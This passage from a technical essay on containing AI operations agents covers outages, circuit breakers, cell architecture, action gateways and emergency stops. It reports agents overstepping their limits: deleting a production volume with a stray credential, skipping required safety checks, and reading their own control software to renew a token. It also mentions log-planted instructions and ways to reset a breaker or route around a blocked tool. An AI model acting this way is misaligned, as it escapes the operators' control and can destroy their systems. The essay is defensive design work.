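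At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failovers. All the healthy capacity came back into service and the connection errors ended. No hardware needed repair, so the failovers themselves had been causing the errors. AWS turned them on again at 2:09 in the afternoon, after EC2 had recovered.

Two other services were harmed by automated repairs that began when no replacement machines were available. From 7:04, failed health checks led automation to shut down Lambda machines while EC2 still had trouble starting new ones. Redshift, a data analysis service, replaces a machine when its credentials expire. During the outage the credentials could not be renewed, so Redshift's automation began replacements it could not finish, and customers could not query the affected databases. Engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing at 6:45, but AWS did not restore the last database until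 4:05 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the rest of the outage had ended. Automation that starts the new machine before removing the old one would avoid this kind of damage.

AWS promised a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Envoy, a widely used program that passes traffic between services, already had a similar limit. It can stop using machines that return too many errors, but by default only up to 10 per cent of the machines in a group, or one machine if that is more, according to Kong's documentation. Either limit should keep one false alarm from emptying a group. But AWS describes a separate limit for each load balancer, so if the same false alarm reaches thousands of them, each can still remove its full allowance. Preventing that would take a second limit on total removals across all load balancers.

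### When to freeze and when freezing does harm

A tripped breaker usually freezes the system in its current state. This is the right response if the system can run unchanged for longer than people need to investigate, as a pool of web servers with spare capacity usually can. Freezing deletions is nearly always right, because a deletion can normally wait a day and a wrong one may be permanent.

Freezing does harm when something in the system expires. EC2 tracks each physical server through a lease that its management software has to renew every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the first two and a half hours of the October outage. Virtual machines already running carried on, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew so many leases at once that they timed out before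 it finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had to hold back incoming work and restart some of the management machines before the leases recovered at 5:28. Breakers should let renewals through, because blocking them for a few hours could cause the same kind of collapse when the block is lifted.

A freeze can also keep healthy machines out of use. NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker* describes the safeguard in NVSentinel, a program that monitors the machines in AI computing clusters and closes faulty ones to new work. By default, the breaker trips when NVSentinel closes half of the machines within five minutes, so in a cluster of two machines the first fault trips it. Only a person can reset it. While the breaker is tripped, NVSentinel neither closes nor reopens machines, so a machine that recovers stays closed even after its status returns to healthy.

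It would be better to block only the actions that remove capacity and allow those that restore it. AWS's engineers did roughly this at 9:36, when they disabled the removals and the healthy capacity returned. Slowing down is another compromise, and suits cases where the alarm could be real. If 60 per cent of a large zone has lost power, Kubernetes still moves work off one node every 100 seconds, which is slow but better than not moving it at all.

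Stopping a database upgrade halfway may leave the database worse off than finishing the upgrade or never starting it. Both Run Command and NVSentinel let work in progress finish after they stop. This is sensible for restarts and repairs but wrong for erasure, where stopping immediately would save the disks that haven't been wiped yet.

NVSentinel's five-minute window has the same weakness as Cluster API's count. In a cluster of 400 machines, a faulty check could close 199 every five minutes without tripping the breaker, and all 400 would be closed in just over ten minutes. NVIDIA also offers an absolute limit, but even with it set to 20 machines, the check could close the whole cluster in less than two hours without tripping the breaker.

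Resetting a breaker can make it trip again. By default, NVIDIA's NVSentinel then processes every health report that arrived during the freeze, and if those reports caused the first trip, they may cause another. The operator can discard them instead. The reset doesn't reopen recovered machines, so the operator has to do that separately.

An agent must not be able to reset the breaker that restrains it. NVSentinel stores the breaker's state in a Kubernetes settings object. If someone deletes that object, NVSentinel creates a new one in the untripped state the next time it starts. An agent with broad permissions whose repairs are blocked could therefore delete the object and restart NVSentinel. The agent's credentials should let it read the breaker's state but not change it.

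## Dividing infrastructure so that an action cannot spread

A cap, a budget or a circuit breaker works only if its software counts correctly, and an empty selector or an outdated list can make it miscount. To set a structural limit, which doesn't depend on counting, the operator divides the service into cells, self-contained copies that each serve some of the users, and gives an agent a credential that works in only one of them. If the company with 400 web servers splits them into 20 cells of 20, an agent with a credential for cell 7 can restart at most 20 servers, even if it mistakenly tries to restart everything labelled "web".

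### The parts of a cell-based service

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes a design with a router, a control plane and any number of cells. The router sends each request to the right cell. Each cell has everything it needs to serve its customers, including a load balancer, servers and a database, and ideally shares no data with the others. The control plane creates and removes cells and moves customers between them.

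An agent with access to a control plane that manages 20 cells could delete all of them. Everyday jobs such as restarting servers therefore need a separate control plane inside each cell. A company that uses Kubernetes can give each cell its own cluster, so that a command sent to one cluster can't select servers in another.

The router usually assigns users by customer ID. A simple method turns the ID into a number, divides it by the number of cells and uses the remainder. This spreads customers evenly, but going from 20 cells to 21 changes the remainder for 20 customers out of 21, who would have to move with their data. AWS describes an alternative that first sorts customers into tens of thousands of fixed buckets and keeps a table of which cell holds each bucket. A new 21st cell then takes over only about one bucket in 21. AWS also recommends a list of exceptions, so that operators can move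 a single customer to a particular cell, for example to isolate one whose requests crash the servers.

### One credential at a time

AWS encourages its customers to put each cell in a separate AWS account. A credential for one account gives no access to another unless someone has set that up. The guidance doesn't discuss AI agents, but the same separation can limit them:

1. A service that the agent doesn't control issues a credential for one cell, which expires after a short time.
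2. The agent makes its changes in that cell.
3. Monitoring software checks the cell's error rate, spare capacity and stored data against the other cells.
4. If the cell passes, the service cancels the credential and issues one for the next cell.

Each credential has to be cancelled before the next one is issued, or the agent will end up with credentials for all 20 cells. The wait before the check has to be long enough for a fault to appear, as in any staged rollout.

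Dividing infrastructure into cells does not contain an agent that can find a broader credential, as the PocketOS agent did. An agent can also still erase everything inside its own cell, so each cell needs its own caps and budgets.

### The arithmetic of 20 cells

With 20 equal cells, losing one cuts off 5 per cent of customers. For the other 19 to take over its work, each must carry 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, more than usual, which is possible only if they normally run at 95 per cent of capacity or less.

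| Number of equal cells | Customers in one cell | Extra capacity needed to absorb the loss of one | Highest safe normal load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.3% | 95% |
| 50 | 2% | 2% | 98% |

The company's servers run at 70 per cent of capacity, so 19 cells could carry the full load at about 74 per cent, and 14 could just do so.

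Spare servers aren't enough to restore service, because the customers' data is in the lost cell. Another cell could keep a live copy, but the copying would make the two cells depend on each other and might repeat a mistaken deletion in both. Moving customers can also spread the fault, because if one customer's requests crashed the first cell, they may crash the next. AWS writes that it did not design cells for failover. It is often safer to leave 5 per cent of customers without service until engineers repair the cell.

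If each cell sits in a single availability zone and the company uses three zones, losing one zone takes out six or seven cells. With seven gone, the remaining 13 would have to run at 108 per cent of capacity. AWS recommends spreading each cell over several zones unless the service itself is tied to a single zone.

AWS asks whether it would be better for every customer to see 5 per cent of requests fail, or for 5 per cent of customers to see all their requests fail. If the failures are random and customers' software retries once, the first option leaves only 0.25 per cent of requests failing, which hardly anyone would notice. Cells are instead useful against failures such as a mistaken deletion, which would otherwise affect every customer.

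### Shuffle sharding

In an ordinary cell, one customer whose requests crash servers can cut off all the others. Shuffle sharding reduces this risk by giving each customer a different combination of workers, which may be servers, queues or databases. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains the method using an example with eight workers, two per customer.

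If the eight workers form four fixed pairs, a harmful customer takes down one pair and cuts off service to a quarter of all customers. If each customer can be assigned any two workers, there are (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 combinations. With many customers spread evenly over them, one in 28, or 3.6 per cent, has the same two workers as the harmful customer. Another 12 in 28 share one worker with it, and 15 in 28 share none. Customers who share one worker keep their service only if their software retries on the other.

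Amazon invented the method for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, to contain floods of hostile traffic aimed at one customer. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each customer's domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. Amazon can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

Shuffle sharding limits how many workers any two customers share, but it does not limit how many workers an agent can take down. The table shows what happens if an agent stops several of the eight workers at once.

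| Workers stopped | Customers cut off with fixed pairs | Customers cut off with shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% or 25% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0%, 25% or 50% | 21% |
| 6 | 50% or 75% | 54% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

For planned maintenance, fixed pairs can be better. An agent can restart one worker from each pair, four in all, at once without cutting off any customers, if the other four can carry the load. With shuffle sharding, stopping any two workers cuts off some customers, so the agent can safely restart only one at a time.

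A single harmful customer still disables two of the eight workers, a quarter of the capacity, and leaves the other six with a third more work. A faulty setting sent to all eight cuts off every customer, however Amazon combines the workers.

AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) extends the method to whole cells, assigning each customer to two of eight cells. If the service stores data, both cells would need that customer's records, which brings back some of the sharing that cells are meant to avoid.

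### Physalia, a database in millions of cells

Amazon took division much further in Physalia, the database described in *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020). Amazon keeps each virtual disk on more than one server, and Physalia records which server has the main copy. If those servers lose contact with each other, the disk can't be used until Physalia confirms a new arrangement.

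An outage in April 2011 prompted the design. A faulty network change made 13 per cent of the disks in one availability zone unavailable. The disks' requests for new arrangements then overloaded a control plane that served the whole region, so customers in other zones also had trouble managing their disks.

Physalia gives each disk its own cell, a tiny database with seven copies on seven nodes. Each node holds copies for many cells, and the control plane tries to give every node a different mix of cells. If bad data crashes the software on all seven of a cell's nodes, only the cell they all share should be lost.

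Software updates posed a subtler problem because a cell works as long as four of its seven nodes do. An update could break three nodes in every cell before anyone noticed, and breaking a fourth would take the cells down. Amazon therefore gives each node a colour, builds each cell from nodes of one colour, and updates one colour at a time. A bad update breaks cells of the first colour while the rest still run the old version. Amazon also monitors for problems confined to a single colour.

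By 2020 Physalia was running in over 60 availability zones. In one data centre, Brooker and colleagues measured how often the server with a disk's main copy reached the database on the first try. The success rate was clearly higher after Physalia replaced the older system, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance (p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵). But Physalia also keeps its data close to the servers that need it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from small cells and how much from location. In a simulation of network failures, placement made losing access up to four times less likely. Neither result measures protection against a mistaken command.

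One accident came closer to testing that, when a bug in the deployment tools put an old version of the software on a few nodes. Those nodes processed some changes differently and corrupted their cells. The corrupted cells looked empty to the control plane, which deleted them. Brooker and colleagues report little harm to customers. The data was divided into cells, but one control plane could still delete data across them. Amazon added a rate limit and a stop button to the control plane.

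### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Any part that all the cells share can spread a mistake to all of them. The router is one such part, and AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible because it can't be divided in the same way. In Google's 2019 outage, the shared parts were control jobs that spanned several locations, and in its June 2025 outage, the shared part was a table of policies.

Google Cloud runs a program called Service Control separately in each region to check customers' API requests against their quotas and other policies. Engineers added a new quota check and released it region by region. The faulty code needed a policy change to trigger it, so it never ran during the release and the rollout did not test it, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025).

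On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered a Google database. According to Google's report, which Ventrata reproduced on its status page, the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in region after region. Google had separated the programs by region, but they all read the same data. An agent that edited one policy could cause the same outage without exceeding any limit on the number of records it can change.

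Google's services also could no longer prove their identity to one another, so some couldn't fetch the data they needed, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. BTW Media reports that the main failure did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running.

Google bypassed the faulty check, and most regions recovered within two hours. One large American region took much longer because its policy database became overloaded, according to the preliminary statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Google concluded that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code one region at a time, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

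### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, runs servers in hundreds of cities. Its configuration system could change all of them within seconds, so the physical distance between them gave little protection against changes made through that system.

The first outage began on 18 November, when engineers were updating permissions on a database cluster one part at a time (Cloudflare, 2025). A query on the updated part returned duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, so the gradual change to the database caused an immediate change everywhere else.

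The gradual change also made the failure harder to diagnose. Some runs of the query used the updated part of the database and others didn't, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but Cloudflare didn't stop the faulty files until 14:24, almost three hours after the errors began.

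If Cloudflare had sent each new file to 5 per cent of its servers and waited ten minutes, the test would probably have caught the fault on those servers. But a new file came every five minutes, so the company would have had to refresh the file less often or let several versions spread at once.

Shared login systems spread the damage further. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that had also failed. Cloudflare's own security systems also kept some staff from the tools they needed.

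The second outage, on 5 December, also began during a gradual rollout. Cloudflare was releasing protection against a newly discovered security hole when engineers found that an internal testing tool didn't support the change. They turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which triggered a years-old bug in the older version of the traffic software. Websites accounting for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

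The other 72 per cent were unaffected mainly because they used newer software or different security rules. Those differences had a similar effect to cells, although Cloudflare had not set them up as cells. Running two versions of a program can limit the spread of a bug that identical cells would all share.

### Staging configuration changes

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, attributes both outages to configuration changes that skipped the staged release used for software. Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, with an automatic reversal if something went wrong. The company conceded that it rarely needs to make a change almost instantly, and promised to release configuration the same way as software by the end of March 2026.

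The repair work caused another outage before it was finished. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup job that was meant to replace a risky manual process. The job requested the customer address ranges awaiting deletion but left the filter's value blank, so the server returned every range and the job began deleting them all. An empty filter had a similar effect in Google's Diskerase accident.

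The job worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then about 1,100 of the 4,306 ranges had gone offline. At that rate, it would have removed the rest in less than another two and a half hours. If Cloudflare had divided the ranges into 20 equal cells and given the job a credential for only one, it could have removed at most 216 ranges, even if it had the same bug and nobody stopped it.

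Cloudflare declared the plan complete in spring 2026. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them if the network's health declines. Software that can't read a new file now keeps using the old one where possible. The company also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services during an outage, and more than 200 people practised using them.

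Some of Cloudflare's systems now resemble cells. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, has several independent copies for different groups of customers. Updates go first to a copy that serves only free customers. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases this way in one week, often with several in progress at once, so staged releases can still be frequent. The company was still extending the arrangement to other systems, and it promises only that configuration no longer spreads instantly "in most cases".

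By late October 2026, Cloudflare had published no report of a newer outage of its own. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company called the November outage its worst since 2019, and events that rare are unlikely in any period of a few months. On 26 November its dashboard and API partly failed, but cached pages and security features kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026).

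### What cells cost

AWS points out that a service with 30 servers can sometimes divide the same 30 among its cells, but overhead still grows. If every cell needs a database with three replicas, 20 cells need 60 replicas, though each can be smaller than the replicas of one large database. Cells also can't share spare servers, so 20 cells need 40 spares to survive any two failures, while a single pool needs two. The company also needs a router, and tools to update and monitor 20 cells.

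Load is rarely spread equally across cells. If there are 20 cells and one customer generates 10 per cent of the traffic, its cell needs twice the average capacity, and losing that cell does at least twice the average harm. Splitting the customer across two cells helps, but its requests may then need both. AWS's *Set up a serverless cell router for a cell-based architecture* describes a router that tracks how full the cells are and requests new ones. This helps with growth, but it adds automation to the router, which every cell relies on. Grafana warns users of its monitoring database that shuffle sharding can also create imbalance.

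Some tasks, such as searching all customers' records, have to cross cells. If each cell is available 99.9 per cent of the time and the cells fail independently, all 20 are available at once only 98 per cent of the time. AWS suggests keeping such requests to a small share of the total and sending them through the router instead of letting cells call each other directly.

Agents also have work that spans cells. Installing a security patch on 20 cells, one at a time with a 30-minute check after each, takes ten hours plus the installation time. An operator in a hurry may be tempted to issue one credential that can change every cell, which removes the limit when a mistake is more likely. For investigations, a credential that can read every cell but change none is a better compromise, though anyone who steals it could read all the customers' data.

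## Enforcing limits between an AI agent and the infrastructure

An operator can write "never restart more than five servers at once" into an agent's instructions, and the agent will usually comply, but the instruction can't block a command for 400 servers if the model produces one anyway. A restart tool that rejects any list longer than five will block that command, whatever led the model to produce it. The agent could still bypass the tool and contact the servers directly, unless its credentials work only through the tool.

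Instructions are still worth writing, because they made overstepping much rarer in the tests by Qu and colleagues. But they don't reduce the damage the worst accident can do.

In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Mehta (2026) gives an example from Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing cloud systems. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent found a past case in its memory where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. A tool that ran the five checks itself would have blocked the shutdown.

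Enforcing a limit with software on the agent's own machine isn't much safer. In an early test, the same agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, expired. The agent read the source code of its own control software, worked out the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new token for later use. No attacker was involved. Microsoft then moved the code the agent writes into a separate small virtual machine, away from the software that issues credentials and applies policy. By default, that machine can't open outside connections.

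### One change through an action gateway

An agent's changes must pass through an action gateway, a service that checks them against the limits. Suppose an agent finds that 12 of a company's 400 web servers are running short of memory and tries to restart them. The company allows up to five restarts at once, requires at least 300 healthy servers, and limits the agent to 20 restarts a night.

| Step | What happens |
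|---|---|
| Typed request | The agent fills in fixed fields: restart, web pool, servers 201 to 212, incident 5512 |
| Identity | The gateway confirms which agent is asking and on whose behalf |
| Target list | The gateway looks up the names and finds 12 servers, all in the web pool |
| Limits | All 400 servers are healthy, so the gateway sets aside 12 restarts from the budget and reserves five slots |
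| Dry run | A trial of the first batch reports five servers and nothing else |
| Execution | The gateway restarts servers 201 to 205, using a credential that the agent never sees |
| Verification | The five servers pass their health checks and the website's error rate is steady, so the next batch can begin |
| Record | The gateway logs the request, its decisions and the results where the agent can't edit them |

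Typed requests prevent some mistakes before any check runs. If a field accepts only server names, the agent can't enter the label "web", as it could in a free-form command. The gateway still has to check the field values as well as the tool name, because the same tool can set the number of copies of a program to 400 or to zero.

The agent needs its own identity so that the company can restrict it or switch it off without locking out an engineer. When it works on someone's behalf, the gateway should allow only actions that both the agent and that person are permitted to take. Otherwise, a junior employee could use an agent with broader permissions to restart servers that the employee isn't allowed to touch.

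The gateway should check the result of the dry run against the limits too. If the change needs a person's approval, Podala Narasimha's design ties the approval to a fingerprint of the exact tool and arguments and gives it an expiry time. An engineer's approval to restart server 217 therefore covers only that restart, and the agent can't reuse it an hour later to restart all 400 servers.

Microsoft has a way to let ordinary tools make a change without giving them a credential. According to Mehta, the tools receive a placeholder, which a proxy outside the agent's machine exchanges for a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent saves it to a file or quotes it in a report, nobody can use it again.

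Verification shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, because agents in the tests by Jha and colleagues often didn't report unsafe steps. In the example, if the website's error rate rises after the first batch, the gateway stops and leaves seven of the 12 servers unchanged.

A useful refusal includes the reason and the number of free slots, so the agent can request less. Podala Narasimha's design has a circuit breaker for agents that keep trying regardless. It hands the incident to a person after repeated refusals, repeated failed repairs of the same object, or a change that doesn't improve the signal that prompted it.

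If the gateway fails, the safest response is to stop all agent changes. In Podala Narasimha's example policy for Kubernetes, the server rejects a request if the check can't run. Engineers then need a separate way to make urgent repairs, and the agent must not be able to use it.

### Closing the other routes

A gateway does not limit what an agent can change if the agent holds, or can find, credentials for another route to the same systems. The PocketOS agent found such a credential in an unrelated file. A more ordinary case is an agent with a limited restart tool and a general command line that runs under its developer's login. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues forbid agents from using their developers' standing credentials. Agents receive the permissions they need only on demand.

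The gap can arise even when the product asks before acting. After the Kiro outage, AWS told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer's permissions were too broad.

Operators can miss a route to a blocked action even when they are looking for it. Mehta reports that Microsoft had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still get the same effect by running commands another way, which skipped the check. Microsoft has closed that gap, and its reviewers now ask whether the agent can produce each effect by another path. This means starting from the effects that need a limit, such as restarting or deleting a server, and trying every tool and credential the agent has that might produce them.

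An agent can affect infrastructure indirectly through other programs, as when it edits a configuration file and an update system then restarts the servers. AWS's operations agent refuses to hand a role to another service because that service could then do things the agent is not allowed to do.

### Google's AI Operator and Actus

Google separates the agent that decides on a repair from the software that carries it out. The agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to an alert. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and chooses a repair. One common repair is draining a cluster, which means sending its traffic elsewhere. AI Operator can't do this itself and must send the request to Actus, a separate control plane.

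Actus gives the agent a list of available tools and turns the agent's request into an exact plan. It then follows fixed rules to do a dry run, confirm that the action relates to an open incident, check for other actions in progress, and enforce a rate limit across all callers. Before a drain, it also checks for enough capacity elsewhere.

The last check is a risk assessment, which considers current software releases, other incidents, the time of day and how much unreliability the service can still afford. Draining a cluster may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at a region's busiest hour. When the risk is high, Actus lowers the agent's autonomy for that request and asks an engineer to approve it. Google defines five levels of autonomy:

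| Level | Who investigates | Who approves | Who carries out the change | Who handles novel incidents with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| L3 | AI | AI, for defined cases | AI | Person |
| L4 | AI | AI | AI | AI |

AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations, so a downgrade moves a request from L3 to L2. After a repair, it waits for a set time and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. If it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it passes the incident and its notes to an engineer.

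An agent has to earn L3 for each type of incident by matching answers that experts have verified. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents and scores their repairs strictly. If the right repair was to roll back a particular version of a particular program, an agent that proposes only "rollback" gets no credit. This is a sensible standard for blast radius, because many of the accidents described earlier involved the right type of action on the wrong target.

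AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often its repairs were right or what thresholds Actus uses. Requiring an open incident gives limited protection, because an incident shows that something is wrong but not that the proposed repair will help. During a large outage, there may also be dozens of open incidents to cite. The capacity and concurrency checks are stronger in this respect because they limit mistaken repairs as much as correct ones.

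The time savings Google reports come from L1 tools, which mainly give engineers information. One tool, which suggests a likely cause and ways to confirm it, cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent in a randomised comparison. Another builds a dashboard for each incident from anomalies, similar past cases and the relevant playbook. Google credits it with saving about 44 per cent of the time in the incidents it supports.

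The 44 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Google doesn't describe how it made the comparison, and engineers can also start repairs from the dashboard, so information may not account for all of the gain. Still, both results suggest a company can save a lot of time before it lets an agent change anything.

### Microsoft's network agents

Microsoft lets agents do more on their own, at least on its network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in a cloud network serving millions of customers. One agent classifies the incident, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth verifies the result. If verification fails, the system restores the previous configuration automatically.

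No single action may affect more than a set number of devices or services. Before each action, the system works out which services and customers would suffer if the action went wrong. It also checks that the network has enough redundancy to lose the affected device temporarily, and that other work in progress won't make the effects worse. It blocks any action above the threshold and refers it to a person. Separate limits cover how often the agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once.

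Malik also uses five levels of autonomy, but the numbers don't match Google's. At Malik's level 1 a person approves each action in advance, as at Google's L2. At level 2 the agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards, and at level 3 it acts in approved categories without human involvement. Level 4 lets the agent refine its own operating procedures, which none of Google's levels do. An agent at that level must not also be able to rewrite its limits.

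An agent moves up a level of autonomy after a sustained period of good results, measured by its success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often people overrule it. It moves down automatically. If it fails too often on one kind of incident within a set time, it loses autonomy for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds of incident, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice.

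Google's downgrades depend on conditions at the time of the request, while Malik's depend on the agent's record. The two would work well together. A downgrade based on failures comes only after some failures have happened and been noticed, so the cap on devices has to keep those failures small.

Malik reports that when the type of failure is well understood, the system resolves over 90 per cent of incidents on its own, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in under 5 per cent of cases, with no effect visible to customers. No action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

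These are good results, but Malik gives neither the number of incidents nor the limits in force. The number matters because harmful actions should be rare. If the agents took 300 actions without harming a customer, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). After 30,000 such actions, it would be at most about 0.01 per cent. Without knowing the limits, readers will also find it hard to tell whether the unnecessary actions did no harm because the agents chose harmless ones or because a tight cap contained them. The 90 per cent applies only to familiar failures, and Malik notes that rare and novel ones still need people.

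### A reference design for Kubernetes

Google and Microsoft built their gateways for their own systems. Podala Narasimha's design, published in October 2026, uses mostly existing open-source parts that any company running Kubernetes could install. It assumes that an attacker may completely control the agent, for example through instructions planted in a log file, and puts every limit outside the agent.

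The agent can connect only to the gateway, the model it runs on, and the service that looks up network addresses. It has no network route to the Kubernetes control plane. Behind the gateway, small programs called tool servers hold the credentials and make the changes.

Suppose an alert reports errors in the checkout service of a payment system:

1. One agent, with read-only tools, summarises the logs.
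2. A second agent, which never sees the raw logs, reads the summary and proposes a restart.
3. The gateway holds the request because the service is in production.
4. An engineer approves that exact request.
5. A tool server sends the change to Kubernetes, which checks it again before applying it.

The gateway's decision depends on the type of action and the environment:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
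|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as a dry run or a suggested code change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews any code change before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting or rescaling | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

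The table depends on the gateway identifying the environment correctly. The gateway has to look up which environment the target is in, because the agent may be mistaken. For example, the PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted a production volume.

The second check, inside Kubernetes, guards against mistakes in the gateway's rules and stolen credentials. Podala Narasimha's example policy stops agents from deleting the main kinds of application, scaling them to zero copies or changing the control plane's section of the cluster. If an attacker plants an instruction in a log to scale the checkout service to zero and the agent follows it, both the gateway and Kubernetes reject the request.

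The examples need some work before use. Both checks reject zero copies but allow one, so an agent could cut a service from 400 copies to one unless the engineer refused approval. A better rule would compare the old and new numbers and reject any cut of more than, say, 10 per cent.

The example Kubernetes policy also applies only to identities in the agents' own section of the cluster. In the full design, the tool servers make the changes under identities in a different section, so the policy as printed wouldn't check those changes. Podala Narasimha includes the tool servers' identities when describing the full design, but an operator who copies the example has to add them to the policy.

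Nobody has measured how well the design works. Podala Narasimha presents it as an analysis and proposes experiments. Any operator could adopt one of these by switching off the upper layers in a test environment and confirming that the lowest one still blocks the harmful change. That test would expose the identity gap in the example policy.

### Emergency stops

All of these designs also need a way for people to stop the agents when automatic checks miss something. Google's version, the Red Button, lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 autonomy from all agents at once. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option because the agents can still investigate and propose repairs, which may be useful during an outage. Pausing everything is better kept for mistakes such as a wrong deletion.

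Podala Narasimha's emergency stop targets a single agent. One prepared action cancels its credentials, shuts it down, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. If the gateway is the only route to the infrastructure, cancelling the credentials is enough even if the agent is still running. But a credential valid for 12 hours may keep working after the agent has lost the right to request new ones, so short lifetimes make the stop faster.

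An emergency stop also has to work during the outage it is meant to end, so it should run on separate infrastructure, unlike Google's diagnostic tools in the 2019 outage. Engineers should practise using it and time themselves.

### Defaults in two commercial agents

Most companies will buy an operations agent instead of building one, so the default settings matter a great deal. Azure SRE Agent and AWS Ops Agent both start without permission to change anything, but they behave differently once an operator grants it.

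| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | Read only | No role for making changes |
| Approval | Depends on the mode | Required for every change |
| Reach of a change | Whatever the agent's permissions cover | The approved operation on the approved resources |
| Deletion | Blocked | Refused, even with approval |
| Changing permissions | Possible if the operator has granted that right | Outside the standard role |

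In October 2025, Microsoft stated that its agent never changed Azure resources by default without explicit human approval. The current documentation still gives Review mode, in which the agent waits for approval, as the default for the agent as a whole, but it lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. An operator who grants write access and then sets up a response plan without changing this setting gets an agent that acts without approval. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching anything to Autonomous.

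The Azure agent's permissions can cover one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, which may hold everything a company runs. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource. The choice of scope is the main limit on how many machines an autonomous agent can affect. The block on deletion doesn't stop the agent from restarting or shutting down every server in the group, because those count as ordinary changes.

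AWS was slower to let its agent make changes. According to its earlier security documentation, the agent's tools could not alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company added the ability for the agent to make changes at an operator's request. On 2 December it added repair plans that run one stage at a time, with instructions for stopping a plan and reversing its changes.

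The standard role for these changes sets the agent's maximum permissions. Its policy, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits almost every action on every resource, except those involving identities and accounts. However, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) quotes AWS's explanation that each approval produces a temporary credential that covers only the approved operation and resources. The agent can also use only operations on a list that AWS maintains.

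Takayama tested the agent on two repairs in a demonstration system. The agent repaired a broken network route after Takayama approved the change. It could not restore a missing firewall rule because AWS's list of permitted operations did not include that action, even though the agent's role allowed it. The agent therefore never held the full permissions of its role, but someone had to restore the firewall rule by hand.

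AWS's approach bounds each change more tightly, because the agent can't go beyond the list a person approved. But that person may approve a list of 400 servers without reading it, so a numerical cap would help with both products.

### What official guidance asks

Governments have begun to recommend similar limits. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks.

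According to the guidance, agents should work under constraints they can't override and must not change their own privileges. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. When the situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer the problem to a person. The guidance also recommends isolating agents to limit the blast radius of a failure, denying them write access to logs, and increasing their autonomy in stages.

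In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own, and have a way to interrupt or stop them.

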